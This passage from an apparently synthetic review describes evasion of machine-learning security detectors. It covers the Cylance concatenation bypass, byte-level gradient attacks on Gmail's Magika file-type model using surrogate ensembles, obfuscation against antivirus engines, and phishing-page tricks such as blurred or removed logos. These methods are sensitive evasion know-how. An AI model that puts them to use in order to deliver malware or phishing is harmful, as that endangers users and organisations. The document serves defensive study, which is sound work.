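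CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from a Carnegie Mellon University group that handles reports of software flaws, gives a success rate of about 85% in Skylight's tests and 50% in Cylance's. The two figures can't be reconciled because the warning doesn't specify which files Cylance used or what the company counted as a success. Cylance also objected to Skylight calling the method a "universal bypass", saying it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components and only in certain circumstances. But Skylight had also run the altered malware on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, and no other component had stopped it.

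The dispute has little bearing on how serious the flaw was, because an attacker whose first file fails can try another. The CERT Coordination Center concluded that finding one that works would take little effort at either rate.

### Cylance's response

Skylight, which discovered the attack, published its findings on 18 July without warning Cylance. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, explained in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that he and his colleague didn't regard the bypass as a software vulnerability. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) called the decision not to warn Cylance completely irresponsible.

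In its first statement, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem and promised an automatic update within days. On 21 July it announced that it had fixed the scoring system on its own servers and that customers' machines would receive a new version over the next few days. The fix therefore took about three days for cloud scoring and somewhat longer for the software on customers' machines.

BlackBerry Cylance described three changes:

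- It added checks to the parser, the component that extracts features from a file, to detect manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score.
- It "strengthened the model itself" to detect when certain features carried too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Cylance may have changed the model by retraining it to fit new parameters, or by adding a rule that applies when a few features dominate the score. The parser checks are not a form of retraining.

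Removing features changes the model but doesn't require retraining either. If the owner of the toy spam filter deletes the weight for "thesis" and leaves the others unchanged, the camouflaged spam scores 2.5 instead of 0.5 and the filter blocks it. But the message "free thesis" now scores 2 instead of 0, so the filter blocks that too. Engineers would normally refit the remaining weights to limit such errors, but Cylance doesn't say whether it did. The speed of the update doesn't settle whether Cylance retrained, because Permeh had expected a retrain to be quick, while Ashkenazy had expected it to be slow and costly.

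*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes fixes from mitigations. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation makes a flaw less harmful but leaves it in place. By these definitions, the parser checks are a mitigation, and removing features is a fix only for those features.

Spring and colleagues also explain why organisations can miss flaws of this kind when they patch software. Organisations track vulnerabilities by their CVE identifiers, which are catalogue numbers for known flaws. People usually interpret US government rules that require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities as covering only those with a CVE identifier. The CERT warning lists no identifier for the Cylance flaw. Cylance sent out its update automatically, so most customers didn't need a reminder, but a company that relied on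 its customers to install the update might have had more trouble getting the flaw fixed.

### Whether the update was enough

The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the particular strings that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder to find. It also judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to tamper, because attacks had succeeded on similar networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made such attacks harder, but Xu and colleagues had evaded two PDF detectors with working files three years earlier. Their result supports the center's judgment, although PDFs are not programs. It advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as scanning at the mail server.

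Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block the known strings, but that attackers would easily get around this. He thought a full fix would require Cylance to choose its features again with much less reliance on strings, retrain the network and test it thoroughly. He also pointed out to Vice that the network was biased towards games because it had been raising false alarms about them. Removing the bias could bring those false alarms back. Cylance did more than block known strings, but it didn't say in its announcements how the update affected the false positive rate.

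The company later asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to check the new version. SE Labs altered samples of common malware with Skylight's technique and several others, and BlackBerry Cylance reported that the product's machine-learning features had detected every variation. In its announcement, the company didn't say how many samples were used or whether the testers had reverse-engineered the new model to look for new weaknesses, as Skylight had done with the old one. That would have been a harder test, as McFadden and colleagues found with their hardened Android detectors.

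The update also didn't reach every product promptly. On 7 September, seven weeks after the disclosure, Skylight Cyber reported that the original method still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight couldn't verify this. The SE Labs test covered only the business edition, so its results are compatible with Skylight's report. Cylance's statement in the CERT warning that the vulnerability was "fully remediated" was too broad if it included the home edition.

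### When nobody announces the attack

Cylance could read a full description of the attack, and Skylight gave it further technical details after publication. Malware authors don't explain their attacks, so antivirus companies usually have to learn from the files themselves. Two groups of researchers used VirusTotal to study how quickly the companies learn. VirusTotal is a free service that scans a file with dozens of commercial antivirus engines and shows each engine's result. The researchers submitted altered malware and scanned the same files again later.

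In *MalFusion* (2024), G and Faloutsos reported on malware for routers and other connected devices. They compiled the source code of 13 malicious programs in many different ways for ARM and MIPS processors. Including the altered and harmless versions, this produced 1,750 files. They scanned these with 71 engines and counted a file as detected if at least 8 flagged it.

Their main technique scrambled the text strings in the source code and restored them when the program ran, so the malware behaved as before. For the ARM files in their main set, the average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 25.4 to 2.5, and every file dropped below the threshold of 8. Two weeks later, an average of 20.5 engines flagged the same altered files, and 99.3% of the files were above the threshold again. The results for MIPS files were nearly the same.

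The engines still could not handle scrambling in general. Two months after the first test, the researchers scrambled the original malware's strings in a different way, and every file got through again, with an average of 4.3 engines flagging the ARM versions. Adding filler instructions to the files the engines already detected also cut the average, from 20.5 engines to 5.7.

Individual engines varied widely around these averages. Scrambling reduced Kaspersky's detection rate from over 99% to zero, while ESET's stayed above 70% until the researchers added the filler instructions as well. A customer usually has only one engine, so the risk depends much more on that engine's detection rate than on the average.

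G and Faloutsos then exploited the engines' learning to get a harmless program flagged. They took a 41-line program that sorts numbers, which no engine had flagged, and added the scrambled strings from their altered malware. These strings had been meaningless until the researchers submitted malware containing them. On average, about 7 engines now flagged each of the sorting program's 70 versions, and 6 versions exceeded the threshold. When the researchers rescanned the same files a year later, the average had risen to between 22 and 23 engines. They reported their experiments to VirusTotal and the engines' makers, though they don't say when.

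This is close to poisoning, because anyone who can submit malware can influence what the engines treat as evidence of malware. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger to ordinary software, since the added strings made up much of a tiny program, while a large application contains far more evidence that it is harmless.

A 2025 study, *Challenging Antivirus against Elusive Android Malware over Time*, measured the response over shorter intervals. Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues took 140 Android malware samples, ten for each year from 2011 to 2024, and made four disguised versions of each. One version was obfuscated, meaning its code was rewritten to make it harder to analyse. The other three put the malware inside a harmless app, where it was compressed, encrypted or concealed in an image (steganography). The researchers scanned all 700 files, including the originals, with 79 engines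 five times, at two-day intervals, in December 2024.

The table shows total detections, where one detection means that one engine flagged one file. The unaltered samples produced 4,464 detections in every scan.

| Hiding method | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 8 | Day 8 as a share of 4,464 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 2,018 | 2,655 | 2,672 | 60% |
| Compression | 642 | 1,949 | 2,032 | 46% |
| Encryption | 521 | 770 | 818 | 18% |
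| Steganography | 357 | 660 | 694 | 16% |

For every method, more than four-fifths of the improvement came within the first two days. Detections then nearly levelled off, well below the figure for unaltered malware. In an earlier test that Dell'Orco and colleagues cite, detection of obfuscated Android malware rose from 54% to 90% over four months. The three studies don't show that engines have become faster, because they used different malware and waited different lengths of time before scanning again. The engines that took "two weeks" in the 2024 study may have caught up well before anyone checked.

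Some engines had little catching up to do on compression. On the first day, Avast, AVG, ESET and Kaspersky each recognised more than half of the compressed malware as the original threat. The researchers attribute this to the engines decompressing the files and matching the contents against existing signatures. An engine that does this can detect malware in a new compressed file without an update, provided it already has a signature for that malware.

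Many of the other detections had little to do with the malware. When the researchers scanned the original host app, a simple number-guessing game with nothing hidden in it, four engines called it malicious. Two of the four stopped flagging it after the researchers signed it again with a new developer certificate. When they signed an app that no engine had flagged with the old certificate, it was flagged as malicious too. ESET gave 102 of the 140 encrypted samples the same label, which referred to the small piece of code that unpacked the malware and would also have applied to a harmless payload. An attacker can easily replace a certificate or rewrite the unpacking code, but a developer whose legitimate app has been used as a host is left with a false alarm.

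Neither study can show whether the engines' makers had retrained anything, because VirusTotal reports an engine's verdict and a label but not how the engine reached them. The response to the certificate looks like a simple rule, since changing the certificate alone changed the verdict. The response to scrambled strings is harder to interpret. A new signature would recognise those strings and fail when the scrambling changed, but a retrained network that relied heavily on strings, as Cylance's did, might do the same. The scans measure only how long the engines took to change their verdicts on particular files.

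## Gmail's file-type model: does replacing the model cancel the attack?

Antivirus makers seldom reveal what they change after an evasion. Much more is known about one repair at Gmail, because researchers at Google found the weakness themselves, compared several remedies and published the results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked a small neural network that helps decide how Gmail scans attachments, then tested whether a secretly retrained copy would stop the attack.

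### How a file's type decides which scanner reads it

Thorough malware scanning is too slow and expensive to run on every attachment, so Gmail works in stages. A fast signature check looks for obvious malware. A router then identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. If the router misidentifies a PDF, the PDF scanner never scans it, so the attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner. In his earlier test on Gmail, Evans relied instead on edits to the malware itself.

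Gmail's router includes Magika, a neural network that Google open-sourced in 2024. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and computes a probability for each of 113 file types (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024). Newer versions recognise more than 200 types. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) still describes Magika's reported performance as state of the art. Gmail and Google Drive run it on hundreds of billions of files a week. Every day it sends Gmail's Microsoft Office scanners several million files that older methods would have left unscanned.

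Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the published model to find changes to files that would evade it, and that making the model resist such changes would take significant work. Gmail still adopted it, alongside its older tools, because it was more accurate on many important file types. For those types, Gmail's security then depended on a model that wasn't designed to withstand attack.

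### Changing a few bytes

Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the exact model parameters Google had published. They sent some files through Gmail, and the results matched those of the public model. An attacker could therefore download the model and compute an attack on his own computer.

They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method two of them had helped develop for finding text that misleads language models. A byte can take only whole values, so the attacker can't nudge it slightly in the direction of the gradient. Instead, the program uses the gradient to pick the bytes that matter most, tries other values for them, keeps the replacement that increases the model's error most, and repeats.

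The test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each type. They came from Magika's own test data and were almost certainly ordinary files rather than malware, because Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged. This matters little here, since Magika identifies only a file's type. When the program could change any byte, fewer than three changes made Magika misclassify more than half of the files, and five changes made it misclassify 90%. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so the attacker can ignore the rest, and five bytes are a larger share of what Magika reads than of most whole files.

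Many of these changes would have broken the file. In a second test, on seven common formats, the researchers changed only bytes that the program opening the file ignores, such as those in comments. Thirteen changes were enough for a 90% success rate, and the attack always succeeded when the number of changes was unlimited.

These figures count wrong file types, and causing one is easier than getting malware delivered. The researchers describe a single demonstration of delivery, which they carried out between their own accounts with Gmail's permission. They got a malicious PDF through, but they had chosen one that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, altered it to mislead older file-type tools as well, and removed its file extension. Gmail appeared to send any file named ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. A file without an extension may also fail to open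 on the victim's computer, although this one opened on Ubuntu. The demonstration proves that malware could get through this way, but not how often it would have.

### A secretly retrained copy

The obvious remedy is to retrain Magika and keep the new parameters private. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the model in just under seven days on a computer with a single graphics card, and they note that the whole process can run automatically. Changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the training files, produces a model with different parameters.

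Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything except the new parameters and the exact training files, so he could train his own copy on similar files. When he changed ten bytes per file, 35% of the files that evaded his copy also evaded the retrained model. Against the published model, changing five bytes had been enough for 90% of files to evade detection. Retraining therefore hindered an attacker who trained only one copy.

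The attacker can do better by training several copies with different seeds and looking for changes that fool all of them. At each step, the program picks the replacement that most increases the average error across the copies. Adding just one more copy helped considerably, and with many copies the attack succeeded almost as often as a direct attack on the target.

This works because the seed has only a limited influence on what a model learns. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained on the same data tend to converge on similar solutions. For a linear support vector machine, which has a single best boundary for any given data, the seed makes no difference. Neural networks trained with different seeds end up with different parameters, but they still learn much the same clues to a file's type, because those clues are in the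 data.

Suppose that in the attacker's first copy, changing byte A lowers the score for the correct type by 3 and changing byte B lowers it by 2, so he would choose A. In his second copy, A lowers the score by only 0.5, while B lowers it by 2 again. Averaged over both copies, A lowers the score by 1.75 and B by 2, so he now chooses B. B is also more likely to work against Google's secret copy, because its effect doesn't seem to depend on the seed.

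More generally, let the effect of change $j$ on copy $i$ be

$$s_j + e_{ij},$$

where $s_j$ comes from the data and $e_{ij}$ from the seed. If the seeds' effects are independent, averaging over $N$ copies leaves $s_j$ unchanged and shrinks the typical size of the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. Ten copies remove about two-thirds of it. In a real network, the effects of several changes don't simply add up, but the sum shows why the attacker can do without the secret seed.

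The attacker needs computing power, though probably less than the full seven-day training run required. Fratantonio and colleagues found that Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the training data, so an attacker could stop early. He also benefits from knowing the target's design. *On the robustness of malware detectors to adversarial samples* notes that researchers disagree on whether altered programs that fool one malware detector also fool different ones, so the results for copies of Magika may not apply to an unrelated model.

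### Other private versions that failed

Nasr and colleagues also made the private model differ more from the public one, by changing the network's architecture in one test and which parts of the file it read in another. Both changes reduced transfer from a single copy, but the attacker could train copies with many architectures or reading positions. With up to 4,096 copies covering different positions, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker needed fewer copies if he first sent test files to the live system and used its outputs to narrow down the positions.

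Another defence altered the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. It failed in the same way, because the attacker could use the same procedure to produce more models to practise on. In each case the defender's choice was secret, but the attacker could cover the range of possible choices by training more models.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, using files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes to train a private model. It resisted attacks that changed up to roughly as many bytes as it had trained on, but nearly every larger attack succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training used up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% with 15. At Gmail's scale, even the smaller loss would affect a very large number of files. The researchers built the altered files against the public model, not the one being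 trained, so the experiment doesn't show how well standard adversarial training would have worked.

### Training on scrambled bytes

The defence that worked best scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that mixes data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds. Nasr and colleagues split Magika's 1,536-byte input into 96 blocks, applied one AES round to each, and trained a new private model on the result.

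With the same key, identical blocks produce identical scrambled blocks, so the model can still learn the patterns that distinguish file types. The attacker can't easily predict what a changed byte will look like after scrambling, and there are far too many possible keys to cover by training more copies. Full encryption would hide the patterns from the model as well, because changing a single bit would alter its input too much. Accuracy did drop significantly as the researchers added rounds.

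This defence requires retraining, because the old model couldn't classify files whose bytes have been scrambled with a key. But nobody has to collect and label attacks, since the new model learns from the same kinds of files as before, with the same labels. The extra processing takes less than a microsecond per file.

The researchers tested the defence by giving the attacker 512 models trained with different keys and seeds, and having him fool them all at once. Even with 50 bytes changed, only 20% of his files fooled the private model, and some of those may have been ordinary errors rather than successful transfers. Training 512 models at the pace of the original run would take one machine more than nine years, so the attacker was well equipped even if he stopped each run early.

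Having to change fifty bytes is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The researchers acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because malware has to work but doesn't have to look unaltered. They say most common binary formats can be rearranged to leave more than 1,000 bytes free near the start of the file. They also found that the defended model can fail when an attacker changes many bytes at random. The defence makes the published model much less useful to an attacker, but it doesn't make the private model robust in general. An attacker could still succeed by obtaining the key and parameters, or by querying the live system often enough.

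Google deployed the defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works there. They don't give the response latency, the time from finding the attack to deploying the defence, and they don't report any criminal use of the attack or any independent attempt to evade the new model. Responding was unusually easy for Google because the people who discovered the attack also helped build the defence.

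### Replacing a leaked model more than once

Publishing Magika gave attackers a model they would otherwise have had to steal. Ding and colleagues study the case where an attacker steals a private model and the owner has to replace it without collecting new training data. The replacement may leak too, so each new version has to resist attacks built using any earlier version.

Their method, hidden training, gives each version of the model some extra data of its own. The owner takes computer-generated pictures and alters them until the original model's internal features for them are close to a chosen point, well away from the features of real images. He labels these pictures as the class that attackers want to imitate, adds them to the real training data and trains a new model from scratch. The extra pictures shift each version's boundary in a particular direction, so the versions make mistakes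 on different inputs.

To analyse transfer, Ding and colleagues define the attackable region $R_i$ of version $i$ as the set of inputs that it wrongly accepts as the protected class. Transfer from version 1 to version 2 is then the share of the first region that also lies in the second:

$$T(1 \to 2) = \frac{\text{area}(R_1 \cap R_2)}{\text{area}(R_1)}.$$

They prove, for a simple two-dimensional example, that well-chosen extra data can reduce this share to zero. For later versions, they replace $R_1$ with the combined regions of all the leaked models, which makes the overlap harder to avoid.

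To measure transfer on real models, they generated 1,000 altered images that fooled at least one leaked version and counted how many also fooled the next. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The last column shows the results with an added filter designed to recognise attacks built on earlier versions.

| Version under attack | Leaked versions | Attack success | With filter |
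|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 6 | 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 8 | 7 | 75% | 22% |

Choosing the extra data carefully made a large difference. When Ding and colleagues tested an earlier method that picked the extra images at random, 99.9% of attacks on version 8 succeeded without the filter and 56% with it. Even so, replacing the model stops nearly every attack after one leak but is a weak defence after seven.

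Hidden training lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 92.1% to an average of 91.4%. The main burden is training a pool of 50 candidate models, from which the owner picks the one that best resists attacks on the leaged versions. With these small photographs, training the pool takes about ten hours on one graphics card. Fifty full training runs of Magika would take nearly a year on the machine that Fratantonio and colleagues used, although several machines could share the work.

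The attacker in these experiments used only the leaked models, whereas the attacker in the Gmail study trained further models by the owner's method for most of the defences. Limiting the attacker to leaked models is reasonable for medical images, which are hard to collect, but much less so for the kinds of files that Magika learns from. The 7% success rate against a first replacement is therefore probably too low for a system like Gmail's. The researchers also tested only image classifiers and assumed that the owner would notice each leak.

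### Robustness lost in an update

An update can also create vulnerabilities the old model didn't have, even if the new model is more robust overall. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven existing CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack. They ran a strong attack against every model on the same 2,000 test images, with a fixed limit on how far each pixel could change. They counted the images on which the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one.

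When the new model was the more robust of the two, these losses came to roughly 2% to 6% of all the test images, including those on which the old model had already failed. Angioni and colleagues computed a fresh attack against each model, so these figures don't measure how many old attacks still work after an update. In the worst of these updates, the old model had withstood the attack on 1,169 images, and the new one failed on 126 of them, or nearly 11%. The new model withstood the attack on 144 images that the old one had got wrong, so the total still rose by 18, and a defender who looked only at the average would miss the 126 new failures.

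To reduce such losses, Angioni and colleagues fine-tune the new model, which means training it further from its existing parameters. For each training image they find an altered version $x'$ that makes the following loss as large as possible, and adjust the model $f$ to reduce it:

$$\gamma\,L(y, f(x')) + \alpha\,D(f(x'), f_{\text{new}}(x')) + \beta\,I(x')\,D(f(x'), f_{\text{old}}(x')).$$

The first term is the usual loss for a wrong answer. $D$ measures the difference between two models' outputs, so the second term keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs close to those of the new model before fine-tuning. $I(x')$ is 1 if the old model classifies the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise, so the third term preserves the old model's behaviour only where it was right. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1.

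The defender has to keep the old model and run attacks throughout the fine-tuning, which took 12 passes through the training data. Across the ten updates with the largest losses, this fine-tuning reduced the share of newly vulnerable images by only 0.18 percentage points on average, and the share rose in three of them. Ordinary errors fell by 1.62 points, but overall robustness also fell slightly. An older method that fine-tunes only on unaltered images cut ordinary errors by 4.62 points but raised the share of newly vulnerable images by 11.05 points. McFadden and colleagues had a similar problem with Android malware detectors, where monthly retraining on newly labelled apps undid part of the hardening.

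## Phishing-page detectors: attackers who do not study the model

The researchers who misled Gmail's file-type model needed the model itself or copies trained to resemble it. Phishers seldom seem to obtain either. A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or email provider so that visitors will type in their passwords. It has to look right to them, but many won't notice a blurred logo or an unusual typeface, so a phisher can change a lot without losing victims.

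### Which pages receive a label

Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector run by a leading cybersecurity company. It uses several image classifiers for different tasks, such as identifying logos, comparing a page's appearance with known websites and finding forms that visitors fill in. The detector scores each page, blocks or allows it if the score is clear, and sends uncertain pages to human analysts, whose labels help improve the system. This way of choosing examples to label, called active learning, saves the analysts work. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent them only 9,174.

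A phisher cannot easily query this detector. He would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit his own page and wait to see whether it was added to the blocklist.

Pages are labeled for retraining only if their scores are uncertain, so a phishing page that passes with a confident score goes unlabeled. Some invented figures show how much this can distort the training data.

| Tactic | Pages | Blocked | Sent to analysts | Allowed |
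|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred logo | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| No logo | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The two tactics are equally common, but the analysts label six times as many pages with blurred logos as pages with no logo. If the company retrains on these labels, the detector will probably improve most on blurred logos, although removing the logo gets nine times as many pages past it. More generally, if $n_k$ pages use tactic $k$, the analysts label $n_k u_k$ of them, where $u_k$ is the share with uncertain scores, and $n_k p_k$ get past the detector, where $p_k$ is the share it allows. A very effective tactic has a high $p_k$ and a $u_k$ near zero, so the defender has almost no labels for the evasions that do the most harm.

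Finding those evasions requires a source of labels other than the detector's own queue, such as complaints from victims or the verdicts of other detectors. In *PhishLang* (NDSS 2026), Saha Roy and Nilizadeh tested their detector, a small language model that analyses a page's source code, on 42.7 million domains and compared its verdicts with those from other detectors on VirusTotal. They found 261 phishing pages that the model had missed, 118 of them in Japanese, Spanish, German or Italian. The training data was mostly English, but rather than retrain the model on more languages, they added a program that translates each page into English first, and the model then caught 115 of the 118.

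### The 100 evasive pages

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether real attackers use the optimised adversarial examples that dominate research. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports about AI failures, and found 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to the commercial detector's queue of 9,174 uncertain pages, which imitated the 40 domains that phishers targeted most.

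Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for pages that could be adversarial examples. They stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 or so had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a company adopting a new logo or a site, like Netflix's, changing its background often. Only about 2% of the pages they reviewed looked deliberately evasive, so the detector would have needed regular updates even if no phisher had tried to evade it.

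The most common tactics among the 100 pages were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 left out the logo; 6 of these left out both. Others used a different logo (12), stretched the real one (11), added duplicate forms or grids of images (10), put patterns in the background (8), disguised the login wording (6) or masked part of the page (3). The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several tactics.

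Many of the changes interfere with optical character recognition, which extracts text from images. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and the tricks require no knowledge of the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that these attackers rely on low-effort methods that are unlikely to come from gradient calculations. They acknowledge that they can't be certain without asking the attackers, because a page doesn't show how its maker arrived at the changes. They have published the screenshots so that others can judge.

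The choice of pages is a more serious limitation. An attacker who optimised a page well would aim for a confident "harmless" score, which would have kept the page out of the queue. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but much weaker evidence that they use only simple tricks. It also covers a single month, so it can't show whether a tactic became less common after the analysts labelled examples of it.

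A larger study partly makes up for this, because it didn't select pages by a detector's uncertainty. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 451,514 phishing pages from addresses reported to an industry group between July 2021 and July 2023. They retrained seven published detectors on the same set of brands and found that performance was 20.7% worse than on the tidier data the detectors' designers had used. They then examined 6,000 failures by hand.

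The phishers had removed or recoloured logos, or taken out the login form that some detectors look for. One page just had "facebook" written in capitals in a different font. These tactics are similar to those in the commercial detector's queue, which supports the view that simple changes account for many outright misses too. But the collection contains only pages that somebody noticed and reported, and the phishers may never have faced these seven detectors. Some of their changes may have been careless mistakes rather than attempts at evasion.

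### What a query costs

Attackers in a 2021 contest had much better access to the detectors they targeted than phishers have to the commercial detector. The organisers supplied the source code of ten phishing pages and let contestants submit altered versions to seven detectors, each of which returned the probability that a page was phishing. A version evaded a detector if it looked the same as the original and scored below 0.1. With ten pages and seven detectors, the maximum score was 70, and the organisers broke ties by the number of queries.

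Four teams scored 70, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure an attack's effort in queries, and the winning attack used 47% fewer than the one in third place. However, the winners were two scientists from Kaspersky who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners therefore spent at most 84 person-days, against 12 for third place. They saved 288 queries with up to 72 extra person-days of work, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one query is worth as much as a quarter of a day's work.

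The true difference in effort was probably smaller, because the winners spent some of that time watching the leader board. They had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but when they noticed that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries, they used their knowledge of web pages to make elaborate changes to the pages instead. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated its search, so its 9,982 queries may have taken little human effort.

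A query count therefore measures how demanding an attack is only when the attacker's queries are limited. If each query risks exposing an account, 320 queries are much better than 9,982. If queries are free, the automated attack may well be the least demanding of the four. A query limit would hinder that attack far more than it would hinder an expert, since the winners needed fewer than five queries for each evasion.

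The contest also allows a rough test of retraining, because it ran again in 2022 with ten pages and eight detectors. Gao, Ampel and Samtani entered that year, and their paper *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (2024) reports that the organisers had retrained the detectors on the previous year's submissions. When Gao and colleagues tried the 2021 winners' approach, which hid the phishing content inside a harmless page, they scored only 20 of a possible 80 points.

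They then hid the content in a different way and tried several popular websites as camouflage, which brought 67 of the 80 scores below the threshold. Four of the ten altered pages no longer looked the same as the originals, which reduced the official result to 46 points, still enough for third place. The organisers had also given the detectors new features, so the old approach's failure can't be attributed to retraining alone. A new variant got past the improved detectors within the six weeks of the contest.

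### Cheap attacks and costly ones

Most phishers have less reason than a contestant to work hard on evasion. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) point out in *Multi-SpacePhish* that phishing is meant to be cheap and that most attempts fail. A page that evades the detector still has to persuade the visitor to hand over a password. The researchers therefore compared 12 kinds of attack by what the attacker would need, using 18 detectors of their own.

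The easiest and most realistic attacks changed only the website, which any phisher controls. They took almost no effort and reduced detection by 3% to 10%, though they had no statistically significant effect on some detectors. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small loss, although Yuan and colleagues call these detectors immune. Harder attacks changed the page's features directly, which requires an attacker who already has access to the detector's internal processing. Combining such changes with changes to the website could reduce the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.

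Many attackers could fall between these extremes, because researchers publish the components of some detectors. *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors* (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested DynaPhish, which compares pages with known brands. One neural network finds the logos, buttons and forms in a screenshot of the page. Another compares the logo with a list of about 3,000 genuine ones. If the logo matches a brand but the page's address doesn't belong to that brand, the page is probably phishing. If no logo matches, a third network checks whether the page asks for a password.

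The researchers tried three attacks on the whole system. The table shows the share of phishing pages that it still detected.

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover half of the logo with a white patch | Nothing | 79% | 48% |
| Mislead the logo and password-page networks | Those networks | 78% | 33% |
| Hide every logo, button and form from the first network | That network | 76% | 3% |

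The white patch did this much damage only at its largest size and in one of the shapes tested. A patch covering a sixth of the logo had almost no effect. The other two attacks used gradients to calculate a faint pattern, which the attacker lays over the page. Optimisation therefore works clearly better than guesswork, at least against a detector whose parts are public. Roh and colleagues used stored screenshots because the original phishing sites had gone offline, and they didn't attack any company's live system.

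They also found that blurring the image slightly before the networks process it works as a defence without retraining. In a test on optimised logos, blurring raised the share recognised as phishing from 1.5% to 72.9%, and it hardly affected the first network's performance on ordinary pages. But the researchers appear to have used logos optimised against the system without blurring. An attacker who knew about the blur could account for it, so the defence may be weaker than this result suggests. Blurring also can't restore a logo that a phisher has covered or removed.

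### How much pressure phishers are under

Phishers have little reason to optimise their pages if simple ones get through. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh cite research from 2024 in which Chrome's built-in phishing model detected only 14% of real threats. The model runs on the user's device and has to be small and fast. In their own test, it detected 15.4% of 500 new pages. It caught 38 of the 100 ordinary phishing pages, but at most 11 of the 100 pages in each of four evasive categories.

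The model is only one part of Google's protection. The browser's enhanced setting, which also uses Google's online checks, blocked 44.2% of the pages immediately, and Google's detection rate reached 67.2% within a week. The researchers had built the pages themselves and never sent them to anyone, so Google had fewer chances to find them than it would in a real campaign. They were also comparing Google's tools with their own, which detected 91.4%. Even so, the results suggest that many phishers can profit from a new page for a few hours or days without studying any model.

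The tools that phishers use also suggest that attackers do not study the model. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023. These kits are ready-made packages for setting up phishing pages. Of the 1,300, 284 (21.8%) had no means of evasion, while 600 (46.1%) blocked visitors from particular internet addresses, such as those of security companies and search engines. Some blocked any visitor whose internet provider had "University" in its name. The methods changed little over the four years, and 126 kits contained practically the same list of blocked addresses.

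Cloaking, or turning visitors away, keeps the detector from seeing the page. The classifier then produces no score or label, so retraining it can't help. The defender has to visit the page from an address the phisher doesn't recognise. Ousat and colleagues caution that their collection may lack the most sophisticated phishing kits, because those are harder to find.

The kits are also too old to show how phishers have used recent language models. A more recent result suggests that a detector trained on old data can still recognize phishing pages. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) describes a detector trained on data nearly five years old. On 3,000 phishing sites active in January 2026 and 3,000 harmless ones, its performance was about 10% lower than before, a modest loss after so long without retraining. But this result doesn't show how the phishers made their pages. They could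 be using language models to write more convincing text, or to produce pages faster, without changing the features the detector relies on.

### Planning for attackers who have not appeared

Apruzzese and colleagues argue from their evidence that research should pay more attention to what attacks cost. They acknowledge the opposing view that a defender shouldn't rely on keeping a model secret and should test it against the worst case, because nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future. Many practitioners are unconvinced by that view. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past detection.

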